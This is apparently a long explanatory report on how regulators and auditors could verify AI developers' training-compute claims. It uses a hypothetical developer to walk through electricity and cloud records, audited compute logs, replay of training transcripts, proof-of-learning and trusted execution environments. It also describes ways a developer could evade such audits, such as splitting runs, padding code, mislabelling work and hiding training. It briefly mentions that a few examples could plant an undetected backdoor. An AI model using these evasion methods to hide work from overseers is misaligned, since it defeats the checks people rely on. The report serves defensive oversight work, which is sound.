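More documents would make lying harder, because Larch would have to keep all of them consistent. But Erben and colleagues point out that some hardware in a cluster of 100,000 chips fails about every half hour, and that logs for each chip would be unwieldy. They suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole cluster. Averages are reasonable for routine reporting, but they leave fewer details that could contradict a false total. Erben and colleagues conclude that the regulator or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware to verify the inputs directly.

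### Electricity records and cloud bills

Energy use is a promising check on reported compute because computation takes electricity. A regulator can use the energy consumed during training to estimate how many hours the chips ran, then compare that with the developer's figures. However, under Annex XI a developer can report an estimate of energy consumption, and it might calculate that estimate from its own compute figure, which would make the comparison circular. Meter readings from the electricity supplier would be better evidence, although a data centre's meter also counts the power used for other customers and other jobs.

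Cloud companies hold more specific records. Many developers rent chips from them, and they track usage for billing and performance monitoring, so they know how many chips a customer had, for how long, and how the chips were connected. Tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network for several weeks suggest a large training run. The cloud company could also measure the data traffic between chips to better estimate how heavily the chips were used.

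If Larch had rented its chips, its bill would show 12.5 million chip-hours. That allows at most 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at peak speed, and 9 × 10²⁴ to 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the usual utilisation of 20 to 60 per cent. The bill would therefore refute a claim that the run lasted 26 days instead of 52, but not the claim of 20 per cent utilisation. Larch's figure would be at the very bottom of the plausible range, which is a good reason to ask for more evidence.

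The legal difficulties may be greater than the technical ones. Erben and colleagues note that about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would have to apply its law abroad or secure the cooperation of other governments, especially the United States. As an alternative, they suggest a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud companies to supply the data as proof of compliance. Honest developers might well agree, and the regulator would at least know to look at those that refused. But a cloud company's records are weaker evidence when the developer owns the company, and a developer can split a run among several providers so that none of them sees the whole run.

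Employees are another source of evidence. An engineer who knows that Larch trained on 15 trillion tokens can contradict its report. Whistleblowers can also reveal runs that nobody declared, which comparing declared figures can't do.

### Inferring compute from performance

A regulator could also estimate a model's training compute from its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Researchers have found that a model's loss falls smoothly as its size, data and pretraining compute increase, and that loss helps predict benchmark scores. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. Estimating compute this way needs no confidential information, and it works for models whose developers reported nothing.

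However, a model may do unusually well because its developer found a better way to train it. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN on LessWrong, guesses that new methods in 2026 made pretraining about three times as efficient. If he is right, a regulator using the older relationship between compute and performance would estimate about three times the compute actually used to train a model with these methods. An honest developer would then appear to have underreported its compute, and a developer that had underreported could plausibly attribute its results to better methods.

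In December 2026, Anthropic's Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models had typically been too high. Most of the company's releases that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. According to backslashN, the company later clarified that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

Nesov explains how a careful outsider could be so far off. After Anthropic's statement, Nesov reduced the guess for active parameters in the Claude Opus 4 series from 650 billion to 450 billion, and the guess for training tokens per active parameter from 120 to 60. With these changes, the parameter formula gives about 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, down from the original guess of 3 × 10²⁶. The estimate fell by a factor of four although neither input changed by more than a factor of two. If the number of tokens is a fixed multiple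 of the number of parameters, any error in the parameter count is squared in the compute estimate.

An outside estimate with an error of this size can't show that a developer is lying about whether its model's training compute exceeds 10²⁵. It may still expose a very large understatement, and the AI Office can use it to decide whom to question first. Kaplan's statement also suggests that, at least for Claude, the errors don't cancel out, so an average of several public estimates would still be too high.

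The statement is a developer's report about its own training, and Anthropic benefits from a reputation for efficiency. But there are reasons to give it some credit. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the information puts the company at a competitive disadvantage. McCandlish also said that the company has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June, after calling 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported a California law. Anthropic expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most other developers.

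This is a problem for one proposal in the Joint Research Centre study. In 2025, Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP so that regulators could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. In May 2026, the European Commission described the threshold as under review. If the Commission had adopted their figure, and Anthropic's numbers are right, the automatic presumption would not have covered most of the year's Claude models. The Commission can still designate a model because of its capabilities, regardless of compute, but it would have to justify each designation.

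## Company compute logs checked by an outside auditor

The EU asks developers to report the compute used for each model. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI companies to slow down, proposed that developers account for everything their chips do, including research that never leads to a release. An outside auditor would check the account. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that almost any slowdown needs such reports, because a company could otherwise do the restricted work on chips that nobody is watching.

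Much of the scheme's appeal is that it doesn't depend on new hardware. An auditor could start with the company's own records. David (in Somerville) (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools for verifying a treaty aren't ready to deploy. A pause agreed today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.

### One job, from the log to the disclosure

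Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log, classify and disclose their compute use and have it audited. Suppose Larch adopts these steps, and an engineer there starts a research job like one in the paper's illustrations, using 96,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour), or about 286 chips for two weeks. Larch's database gains a row listing the GPU-hours, the dates, the type of chip (Nvidia's GB200), the job's owner, and the code and dataset. The row also identifies any AI agent that launched the job and any further jobs it started, so an auditor can trace work that no person set up by hand. For inference (running an existing model), the row would instead list the model and the number of tokens, along with a transcript unless the user's terms forbid Larch to keep one.

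Larch then decides whether the job was capabilities work. Dean and Larsen define this as anything that helps make AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer, and propose that AI classifiers and staff share the sorting. Training a stronger model on web text clearly counts. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour is harder to classify, since engineers might learn from the same tests how to improve the model. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work as capabilities than miss work that speeds up progress. They point out that counting everything an AI company does would be simpler and more robust, but they allow exceptions, mainly so that companies can use the rest of their compute for safety research and for serving the public.

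Larch owns several kinds of chip, so it has to convert their hours into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's older H100. If it counts a GB200 as 2.5 H100s, the job becomes 240,000 H100-hours. No single ratio suits every job, because a newer chip gains more speed on some calculations than on others. The choice of ratio can change the result a good deal. If Larch does its research on 40,000 GB200s and serves customers with 100,000 H100s, research takes 44 per cent of its compute when a GB200 counts as two H100s, and 55 per cent when it counts as three. Dean and Larsen would have companies publish their ratios, so that outsiders can at least compare them and notice when they change.

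The job finally disappears into a percentage, which Larch publishes, perhaps every two weeks. Dean and Larsen give an example of such a disclosure, and another for a company that has moved compute away from capabilities:

| Use of compute | Example | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer traffic that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
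| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer traffic that feeds into training counts towards capabilities, so the capabilities total falls from 66 to 20 per cent. (The 1 per cent figure is inferred from that total.) In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest going further, with a cap of 15 per cent from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year.

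The disclosure would also explain the company's methods, estimate its error rate and list discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. In Lifland's account, the auditor has to establish that the compute it can see matches the claimed allocation and that there is no other compute.

### Where the log depends on the company

Software can record the chip type and the hours automatically, but Larch's own staff and classifiers have to judge the purpose of each job and label it. An auditor can't tell from a file called "train.py" what the engineer hoped to learn. The auditor can read the code and question the engineer, though not for every job. If Larch rations capabilities work but not safety work, a team whose project involves both has a reason to call it safety, and the total can become inaccurate. Dean and Larsen worry about mislabelling particularly because it can happen without explicit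 deception.

Dean and Larsen also worry about computing outside the company's own systems, because a database records only jobs that ran where the logging software was installed. They want each company to state explicitly that it does no capabilities work elsewhere. An auditor would still have to take the company's word for this, but a whistleblower would have a specific claim to contradict.

Idle chips produce no rows in the log. Larch has to estimate idle time by subtracting the logged hours from the hours its chips could have worked, which requires an accurate count of the chips. Some chips will be idle because companies keep spares, machines fail and new racks wait to be switched on. But 7 per cent of a fleet of 100,000 is 7,000 chips, and Larch's training run used only 10,000. An auditor would want physical evidence, such as measurements of the current the chips draw, before accepting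 that they were idle.

### How much error a slowdown could tolerate

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, which would put companies under strong pressure to get around it. They estimate that additional auditing measures could keep the error within about 6 per cent even under that pressure.

Mislabelling is probably the easier problem to keep within such a limit. Dean and Larsen would have each disclosure describe, say, 30 projects from outside capabilities research, sampled at random in proportion to their compute. If 10 per cent of the compute in this group belongs under capabilities, the chance that all 30 samples miss it is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. If only 2 per cent is mislabelled, one disclosure would miss it more than half the time, but the 390 samples in six months of disclosures would almost certainly include some of it. This assumes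 that somebody can recognise a mislabelled project, which is doubtful for a reader with only a short description written by Larch and more plausible for an auditor with access to the code.

Sampling can't find jobs that aren't in the database, so an error limit for the whole company also requires an independent count of its chips and of any computing it does elsewhere. This makes the 6 per cent harder to accept, at least until somebody has tried the audit on a company with a strong motive to mislead the auditor. Larsen and Dean say they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

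An error of 6 per cent would be acceptable for some rules but too large for others. If the error is 6 per cent of all compute, a company that reports using 15 per cent for capabilities might be using 21 per cent. That is well over the cap but less than a third of the 66 per cent in the example, so most of the slowdown would remain. A ban on new training runs would be much harder to verify, because 6 per cent of Larch's 100,000 chips could repeat its declared run in about three months. If the error is 6 per cent of the reported capabilities figure, it amounts to only 900 chips, which would take 19 months to repeat the run.

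### Penalties for a false disclosure

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures somewhere that misreporting can be punished. They would start with the safety framework that large developers must publish under SB 53, a 2025 California law. The law forbids these developers to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their frameworks, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. If each false disclosure counted separately, a year of them could cost $26 million. That is a small sum for a company such as Anthropic, which raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to the Associated Press.

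Anthropic now has to make financial filings, and misstatements in them carry more serious penalties. Investors can sue over a materially misleading filing. The chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify quarterly and annual reports, and can face criminal charges if they knowingly certify a false one. The split between kinds of research probably matters to investors because it affects future products, though a lawyer for the company might argue that it doesn't.

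Liability works best for claims with a definite answer, such as that the company used no outside compute, and less well for labels. If Larch calls a borderline project safety research and keeps a memo explaining why, a court may struggle to conclude that Larch lied. Dean and Larsen expect the main benefit to come earlier, because executives and directors would check the figures carefully before signing them. They acknowledge that this wouldn't stop dishonest executives or a conspiracy that the leadership doesn't know about.

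Tort law makes companies pay for harm they cause through carelessness, but it would rarely help here because a wrong percentage doesn't injure anyone directly. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and supports a passage in which Amodei says he wants to keep that liability alongside new regulation.

### Why a bank balance is easier to check

A company's financial accounts also begin as its own records. Investors can trust them partly because an auditor can ask a bank to confirm a balance or a customer to confirm a debt. In 2020 the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion it had reported in Philippine bank accounts probably didn't exist, after the two banks, which could check their own records, said the account documents were false.

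An auditor could check some of Larch's figures against records held outside the company. Customers know roughly how many tokens they bought, chip suppliers know how many chips they delivered, and cloud companies know what they rented out. The auditor could use these records to test the size of the fleet and the share that serves customers. But nobody outside Larch has a record of how much research was capabilities work, which is the figure a cap would depend on. The engineer who ordered the job, the machines that ran it and the people who labelled it are all inside the company.

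Accountants also have detailed common standards. But when *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposed rules for counting compute, its authors knew of earlier public guidelines only from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

An auditor of compute logs may also be less independent than a financial auditor. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now has staff inside Anthropic. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR would meet the independence rules for accountants, because some of its staff have close social ties to AI company employees and it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges also says that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at will. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that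 bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

A less decisive objection is that the company may fund its own auditor. OpenAI paid for the credits used in a METR inquiry into the break-in at Hugging Face, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026), but companies pay their financial auditors too. Stan also reports that California has passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. Certification could help with standards and conflicts of interest.

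### Anthropic's commitments on pacing

In his November essay, Amodei described several voluntary steps to slow Anthropic down. Outsiders can most easily check the pause on general release of new frontier models, because customers would notice if one went on sale. But they couldn't tell whether Anthropic had kept its promise to limit its own employees' use of a new model while it strengthened its controls. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) also reports the release pause, and CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei on both measures.

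Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture can confirm that Anthropic has given them the access it promised, but the public may not see what they find. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training details among the information the company can't share publicly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. Readers of a financial audit don't see most of the evidence either, but the auditor has legal duties to them.

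The six-week delay in pretraining is harder to check. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader, Archimedes, asks whether Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and moved on to later training stages, as it would have done anyway. A public compute disclosure wouldn't settle this, because pretraining and the later stages both count as capabilities work. An auditor would have to examine the individual rows and earlier plans for the chips.

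Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for capabilities research. Anthropic decides which models meet that description. Dean and Larsen's log would help an auditor check the wait, since it records which model ran each internal inference job and links the job to any research jobs that followed. The auditor would still need to know when training ended and whether the model was also running outside the log.

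The 14-day waiting period may matter more than the six-week delay. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues during the delay. Keeping the waiting period throughout the coming period of rapid progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

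Amodei is open to limits on research compute but prefers to block the training or deployment of more capable models until their safeguards catch up. Lifland favours compute caps, partly because research that continues during a training ban can produce a sudden jump in capabilities when the ban ends. A regulator that blocks a training run also has to know that the company isn't running it in another data centre, so Amodei's approach needs much the same audit, with a smaller margin of error.

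## Training transcripts: replaying samples of a recorded run

An auditor who doubts an entry in a developer's log can run part of the job again and see whether the result matches. This tests the record against a real computation, whereas most of the checks in a compute audit compare one document with another. Repeating a whole training run would cost as much as the original, so verifiers would have to replay short samples. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, built a full verification scheme around this idea. (Chinchilla is a large language model from DeepMind.)

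### Shavit's scheme

Suppose Larch trains its model of 200 billion weights under this scheme. The weights don't fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds a part, called a shard. At random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's examples, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip, copies the shard to Larch's storage and computes a hash of it. The chip keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The timing is random because Larch could otherwise load innocent weights just before each snapshot and put the real weights back afterwards.

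Meanwhile, Larch keeps a transcript of the run, containing the code and settings, the random seed, the training data in the order it was used, and a series of checkpoints. An inspector later picks some of Larch's chips at random, checks their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the hashes. For each hash, Larch has to produce a transcript that leads to the weights in the snapshot.

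Larch first hands over only hashes of the transcript. It later takes the transcript itself to a neutral data centre, much like the one in Harack and colleagues' proposal. The program there checks the transcript against the hashes and the rules, and replays some of the segments between checkpoints.

A transcript alone can show that certain data and code lead to certain weights, but not that Larch's chips did this work. A matching hash from a chip shows that part of those weights was in that chip's memory.

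The inspector can find a large run by checking a small number of chips. Larch's run used 10,000 of its 100,000 chips for 52 days. If each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average, a chip in the run has a 93 per cent chance of logging at least one during the run's second half. A chip picked at random from the whole fleet then has about a 9 per cent chance of holding a hash from that period, and checking 24 chips gives a 90 per cent chance of finding one. Searching the whole world takes more work. Shavit estimated that finding any run of about 10²⁵ FLOP among ten million chips would take 232,000 chip inspections a year, which would need about 232 inspectors.

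Shavit left open one central problem, how to test a transcript so that a determined cheat can't pass off a false one. Larch knows exactly how the real run went and might spend twice the run's cost on a forgery. The research Shavit built on assumed a weaker opponent.

### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way for a model's owner to prove that they trained the model and didn't steal it. The owner saves a checkpoint at regular intervals, along with the settings, a list of the examples in each batch, and hashes of those examples. They sign this record and can timestamp it on a public ledger. In a dispute, the verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the recorded steps and measures how far the resulting weights are from the next checkpoint. The verifier starts with the intervals where the weights changed most, because a fabricated record is most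 likely to fail there.

Jia and colleagues tested this on two image-classification networks. They scaled the error so that 1 is the distance between two models of the same design from separate training runs. Repeating a single step gave an error of about 0.001. But repeating all 78,000 steps for the smaller network, with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order, gave an error of about 0.96, almost as large as for an unrelated model. A verifier therefore has to replay short segments and start each one from a recorded checkpoint.

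### Why two honest replays differ

Most calculations in training use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. A computer can therefore follow its rules correctly and still get different sums from the same numbers, depending on the order in which it adds them. Suppose it keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

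Real chips keep more digits, but they also add far more numbers. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different models of GPU split it differently. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) adds that delays in fetching data from memory can also change the order of addition. Each resulting difference in rounding is tiny, but every training step starts from the result of the last one, so the differences grow.

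The simplest remedy is to accept a replay that comes close enough to the recorded result. The tolerance has to be wider than the differences between honest replays, so a false result within that margin will also pass. Longer segments need a wider tolerance because errors accumulate. Researchers soon showed that early schemes of this kind could accept false transcripts.

### Proof-of-training-data

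Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tried to make forgery harder, even for a developer willing to spend more on it than on the original run. Their first defence takes away the developer's choice of starting weights and data order. A program hashes every item in the dataset, combines the hashes with a random number from the developer, and uses the result as the seed for both. If Larch changed one comma in the dataset, it would get a completely different order. Larch has to fix the data before it knows what the weights will be when the model reaches each example, so it can't design examples that push the weights in a convenient direction.

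The second defence uses the fact that models briefly memorise their training data. A model does slightly better on examples it has just seen than on similar ones it hasn't, and this advantage fades as training continues. Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and found that, on average, the advantage for each segment's data was greatest at the checkpoint right after that segment. A checkpoint made up without doing the training lacks this pattern.

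This test only requires running the model on a sample of the data, which takes less compute than training it again. With 1 per cent of the data from every segment, the new tests used about 1.3 per cent of the original training compute. A verifier can therefore test the whole run this way and replay only the segments that look suspicious. The test was also good at detecting when a developer had skipped some of the data it declared.

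Undeclared extra data are harder to find, because the verifier doesn't know which examples to test. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues added computer code equal to 5 per cent of a segment's data. The memorisation test did not detect the addition, but the weights changed by a suspicious amount in that segment, and a replay confirmed the discrepancy. They acknowledge that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would go undetected, as would the few examples needed to plant a backdoor.

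The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of the training data during the run, so nobody can hash that data in advance. This is a serious gap, since developers now commonly follow pretraining with reinforcement learning. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier might instead check that the developer didn't generate the data in a way that makes forgery easier. They also want verifiers to examine the training code, because a replay can match the record perfectly even if the code was written to deceive. Verifiers could, for example, check whether the code measures an error and adjusts the weights to reduce it, as training code usually does. Baker and colleagues describe these defences as heuristic and expect that someone could find new attacks.

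### Replays that match exactly

If honest replays gave identical results, the verifier could compare hashes instead of allowing a tolerance. Srivastava and colleagues got identical results across three types of Nvidia GPU. In their method, the developer calculates with extra digits, rounds after each intermediate result, and records which way it rounded whenever another GPU might round differently. The auditor copies those choices. They tested the method on an image classifier and on the fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) of a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters. A developer could try to cheat by choosing which way to round, but the auditor needed only about 20 to 25 corrections per step, which gives the developer little opportunity to do so.

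Exact matching also makes disputes easier to settle. If an auditor repeats a run and ends up with different weights, the two sides can do a binary search over the hashes of their checkpoints to find the first one that differs. For 1,000 checkpoints this takes about ten comparisons. A judge then has to repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it.

A more direct solution is to make every chip add numbers in the same order, as the software library in *Verde* (2025) does, although this makes training slower. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how Gensyn used this library to train a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. Anyone can replay any step of its pretraining on an Nvidia GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple chip and get the same bits. Gensyn also had to keep the data in the same order however many machines took part, and make each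 random number depend only on the seed and its position in the sequence. The company published the dataset and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and hopes that volunteers will together check the whole run.

In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) exactly reproduced 2,100 steps on larger models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, but only for a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. In their design, the company doing the training seals its record before a public source of random numbers determines which steps the auditor will replay, so the company can't do just those steps honestly.

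A verifier may also struggle to obtain the same chips as the developer. Xia and colleagues report that another project, *Hawkeye* (2026), can reproduce the matrix multiplications of Nvidia GPUs exactly on an ordinary processor. This could help with small samples, but ordinary processors are far too slow to replay much of a large run.

Exact replay is probably not ready for a run like Larch's. Gensyn's model has less than a hundredth as many weights as Larch's, and *OVIG* (2026) describes bit-for-bit replay as difficult to deploy where engineers have optimised training for speed. Verifiers of the largest runs may have to use a tolerance for some time. A tolerance matters less for a limit on compute than for a ban on certain data, since a developer who invents half of a run should leave discrepancies much larger than rounding errors.

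### How many samples to check

Suppose a fraction p of the entries in a record is false, and the verifier checks k entries at random. Each check has a probability of 1 − p of landing on a true entry. The probability that all k checks do so is (1 − p)ᵏ, and therefore:

Probability of finding a false entry = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 0.1 per cent of the entries are false. If the verifier checks 3,200 entries, the probability that it finds no false ones is 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 4 per cent, so it has about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. The total number of entries doesn't appear in the formula, so 3,200 checks work as well for a billion entries as for a million.

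The formula assumes that the developer can't predict the sample and that the verifier recognises a false entry when they replay it. The cost depends on how the false entries are distributed. If Larch trains on batches of 15 million tokens, its run has a million steps. Suppose it saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, giving 10,000 segments, and misreports 1,000 of the steps. If these are spread evenly, a tenth of the segments contain one, and replaying just 30 segments gives a 96 per cent chance of finding one. That takes 0.3 per cent of the compute of the original run. If Larch instead puts all the false steps in ten segments, only 0.1 per cent of the segments are false. The verifier then needs about 3,200 replays, or nearly a third of the run. (Slightly fewer would do, because there is no need to check the same segment twice.)

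More frequent checkpoints would make each replay shorter, but they need a lot of storage. A checkpoint has to include the training program's running averages as well as the weights. At 12 bytes per weight, each of Larch's checkpoints would take 2.4 terabytes, and 10,000 of them would take 24,000 terabytes.

Xia and colleagues tried to reduce the number of replays by concentrating on steps where the reported loss or the change in weights looked unusual. This worked well when they simulated a company that used the wrong learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. For the same chance of selecting a false step, the audit took 49 per cent less time than purely random checks in one test and 67 per cent less in another. But when the company skipped updates, few of the false steps looked unusual, and the audit took 38 per cent longer than random checks. A company that knows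 the method could also report smoother figures to make its false steps look normal.

### Training that never entered the record

Sampling can only find false entries in the record, not training that was left out of it. If Larch secretly continued training after its declared run, the verifier could replay all million declared steps and every hash would match. The verifier could never select the extra steps, however large k is. Shavit accepts that a company could publish transcripts for its large runs and still train other models in secret.

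In Shavit's full scheme, the chips provide some protection against this. A chip used in the extra training may hold a hash for which Larch has no transcript, and an inspector who finds that hash will ask for the transcript. But the chips also have other uses, such as climate modelling, which Shavit had no reliable way to distinguish from AI training. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt from logging, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that the developer lets the verifier monitor. The verifier also has to know how many chips exist.

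Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe another way to look for missing work. A data centre would keep a register of everything its chips do, and the verifier would replay samples from it before using it to calculate how much chip time is left over. They consider this difficult, partly because the replays need a data centre that all sides trust.

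This kind of accounting also gives developers a reason to overstate their declared work. Larch could run a permitted job once, claim to have run it twice, and use the spare hours for secret training. A replay would confirm the job's result but not how many times Larch ran it. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for duplicate entries and requiring developers to keep them rare. Larch could also pad its submitted code with calculations that don't affect the result, then skip them when it runs the job. Baker and colleagues think this would be harder to catch, because the verifier would have to work out which parts of the code are unnecessary.

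## Trusted execution environments: what a signed report from a chip proves

Replaying part of a training run takes extra compute, and a verifier can do it only afterward. A trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area on a chip like the one Town Crier runs in, could supply evidence during the run. The chip signs a report, called an attestation, of which program it loaded. That report could connect Larch's ledger entry to the machine that did the work, even if Larch owns the machine.

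### How a chip isolates and measures a program

On an ordinary server, whoever controls the operating system can read and change everything in memory. A cloud company can do the same to its customers' data through the hypervisor, the software that divides a server into virtual machines. A TEE removes this access. In the usual design, the processor encrypts data before sending it to memory, using a key that the hardware generates and no software can read. The hypervisor still allocates the memory but can read only ciphertext, as Gloria Z explains, although it can observe which addresses the program uses.

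An outsider also needs to know which program is running in there. For this, the machine measures its software as it starts, which means hashing it. Each component hashes the next one before handing over control, and the processor combines that hash with the value already in a special register:

New value = hash(old value, hash of next component)

Software can add to the register but can't set it to a value of its choice, so the final value depends on every component and their order. If Larch changes one line of the operating system, the register will hold a different value, and nothing that runs afterwards can restore the expected one.

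The manufacturer fuses a secret key into each chip. This key certifies a second key, which signs the reports. A verifier follows the chain of certificates from the second key up to the manufacturer, as a browser does when it checks a bank's website. If the manufacturer built the chip properly and kept its own keys safe, a valid report means that a genuine chip loaded software with the hash given in the report.

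### Isolating one program or a whole machine

Intel's SGX isolates a single process, called an enclave. This leaves little code to review, but early TEEs had very little memory and needed specially written software. Newer designs, such as AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, isolate a whole virtual machine with its own operating system. Ordinary training software can run in these confidential virtual machines without a rewrite.

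The drawback is that much more code runs inside the protected area, and a flaw in any of it could undermine the result. The start-up measurement may also cover the operating system but miss a training program started later. *EnclaveX* (2026) addresses this by extending the operating system to hash the machine-learning program when it runs. A separate service, also inside a TEE, gives the program its secrets only after checking that hash. The design is also meant to keep out administrators who can log in to the virtual machine.

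### Bringing in the GPUs

Most of the work in training happens on GPUs, which are outside the processor's protected area, so NVIDIA has built protections into its GPUs, starting with the Hopper generation. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, each Blackwell GPU (the generation after Hopper) has a private signing key that is fused in at manufacture and never exposed to software. The GPU measures its firmware as it starts and sets up an encrypted session with the driver inside the confidential virtual machine. The virtual machine collects a signed report from the GPU and sends it to the verifier along with the processor's report. If Larch attached a GPU without these features, the virtual machine would have no valid GPU report to send.

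NVIDIA has extended this protection quickly. An earlier driver supported it on only one Blackwell GPU at a time, according to the release notes. NVIDIA now supports up to eight, and encrypts NVLink, the fast connection between them. Its newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, protects a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. The system is in production, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*.

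*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same jobs on one eight-GPU server with the protections on and off. With them on, training a model with 41 billion weights took 15.8 seconds per step instead of 13.95, or 13 per cent longer. A mixture-of-experts model of similar size took 11 per cent longer. Encrypting the data that the GPUs exchange caused the delay; the calculations themselves were no slower. The slowdown reached 24 per cent in training with 8-bit numbers. If Larch's 52-day run slowed by 10 to 13 per cent, it would take five to seven days longer.

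The performance loss is usually smaller when running a finished model. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, put it at about 1 to 3 per cent for a well-configured system, and NVIDIA measured between 1 and 7.5 per cent in its own tests. With unmodified software, however, one of Asad and Grunseid's tests showed a loss of 34 to 39 per cent, because the GPU kept waiting for encrypted copies to finish. Patches brought the loss on a single GPU below 1 per cent. NVIDIA's claim that customers can protect a model with no code changes therefore looks optimistic.

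None of these figures covers training across many servers, and Larch's run would need 1,250 servers of this kind. Normally a network card can read directly from a GPU's memory. Confidential mode blocks this on the hardware Asad and Grunseid tested, so the data must go through the processor over an encrypted link. That link carried about 10 gigabytes a second, a fifth of what a 400-gigabit network card can handle. A new standard for connecting devices securely should let the data bypass the processor once hardware and drivers support it.

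*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes current systems as typically unsuitable for large-scale training. In June, at the confidential computing conference CC Summit (2026), NVIDIA presented a way to protect several machines together. According to the programme, attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one system is a challenge, and Larch would have to attest 10,000 GPUs.

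### One training job, from approved code to the ledger

A smaller job is feasible today. Suppose Larch rents an eight-GPU server to fine-tune a model on a hospital's patient records. The hospital agrees on condition that only an approved program handles the records, and a regulator will later want to know what went into the model.

The hospital's engineers first read the source code for the training program and the operating system, then build the software themselves and hash the result. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces the same bits, they know that the hash corresponds to the code they read. The regulator can repeat the build but must trust someone else's review of what the code does. Reproducible builds are still uncommon, and Larch may not want outsiders to read its code. Without a review, the hash would show only whether Larch ran the same program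 each time.

Larch then starts the virtual machine. The cloud company's hypervisor could load the wrong software, but the processor would measure whatever the hypervisor loaded. So far the hospital has only Larch's word that the right program is running.

The hospital sends a fresh random number, which the report has to include. Otherwise Larch could reuse a valid report from last month, when the machine was running the approved program. On an Intel machine, the processor puts the measurements and the random number into a report and adds a code that only the hardware can compute. The hypervisor passes the report to a small SGX enclave, which checks the code and signs the report. If the hypervisor alters the report before the enclave receives it, the check fails.

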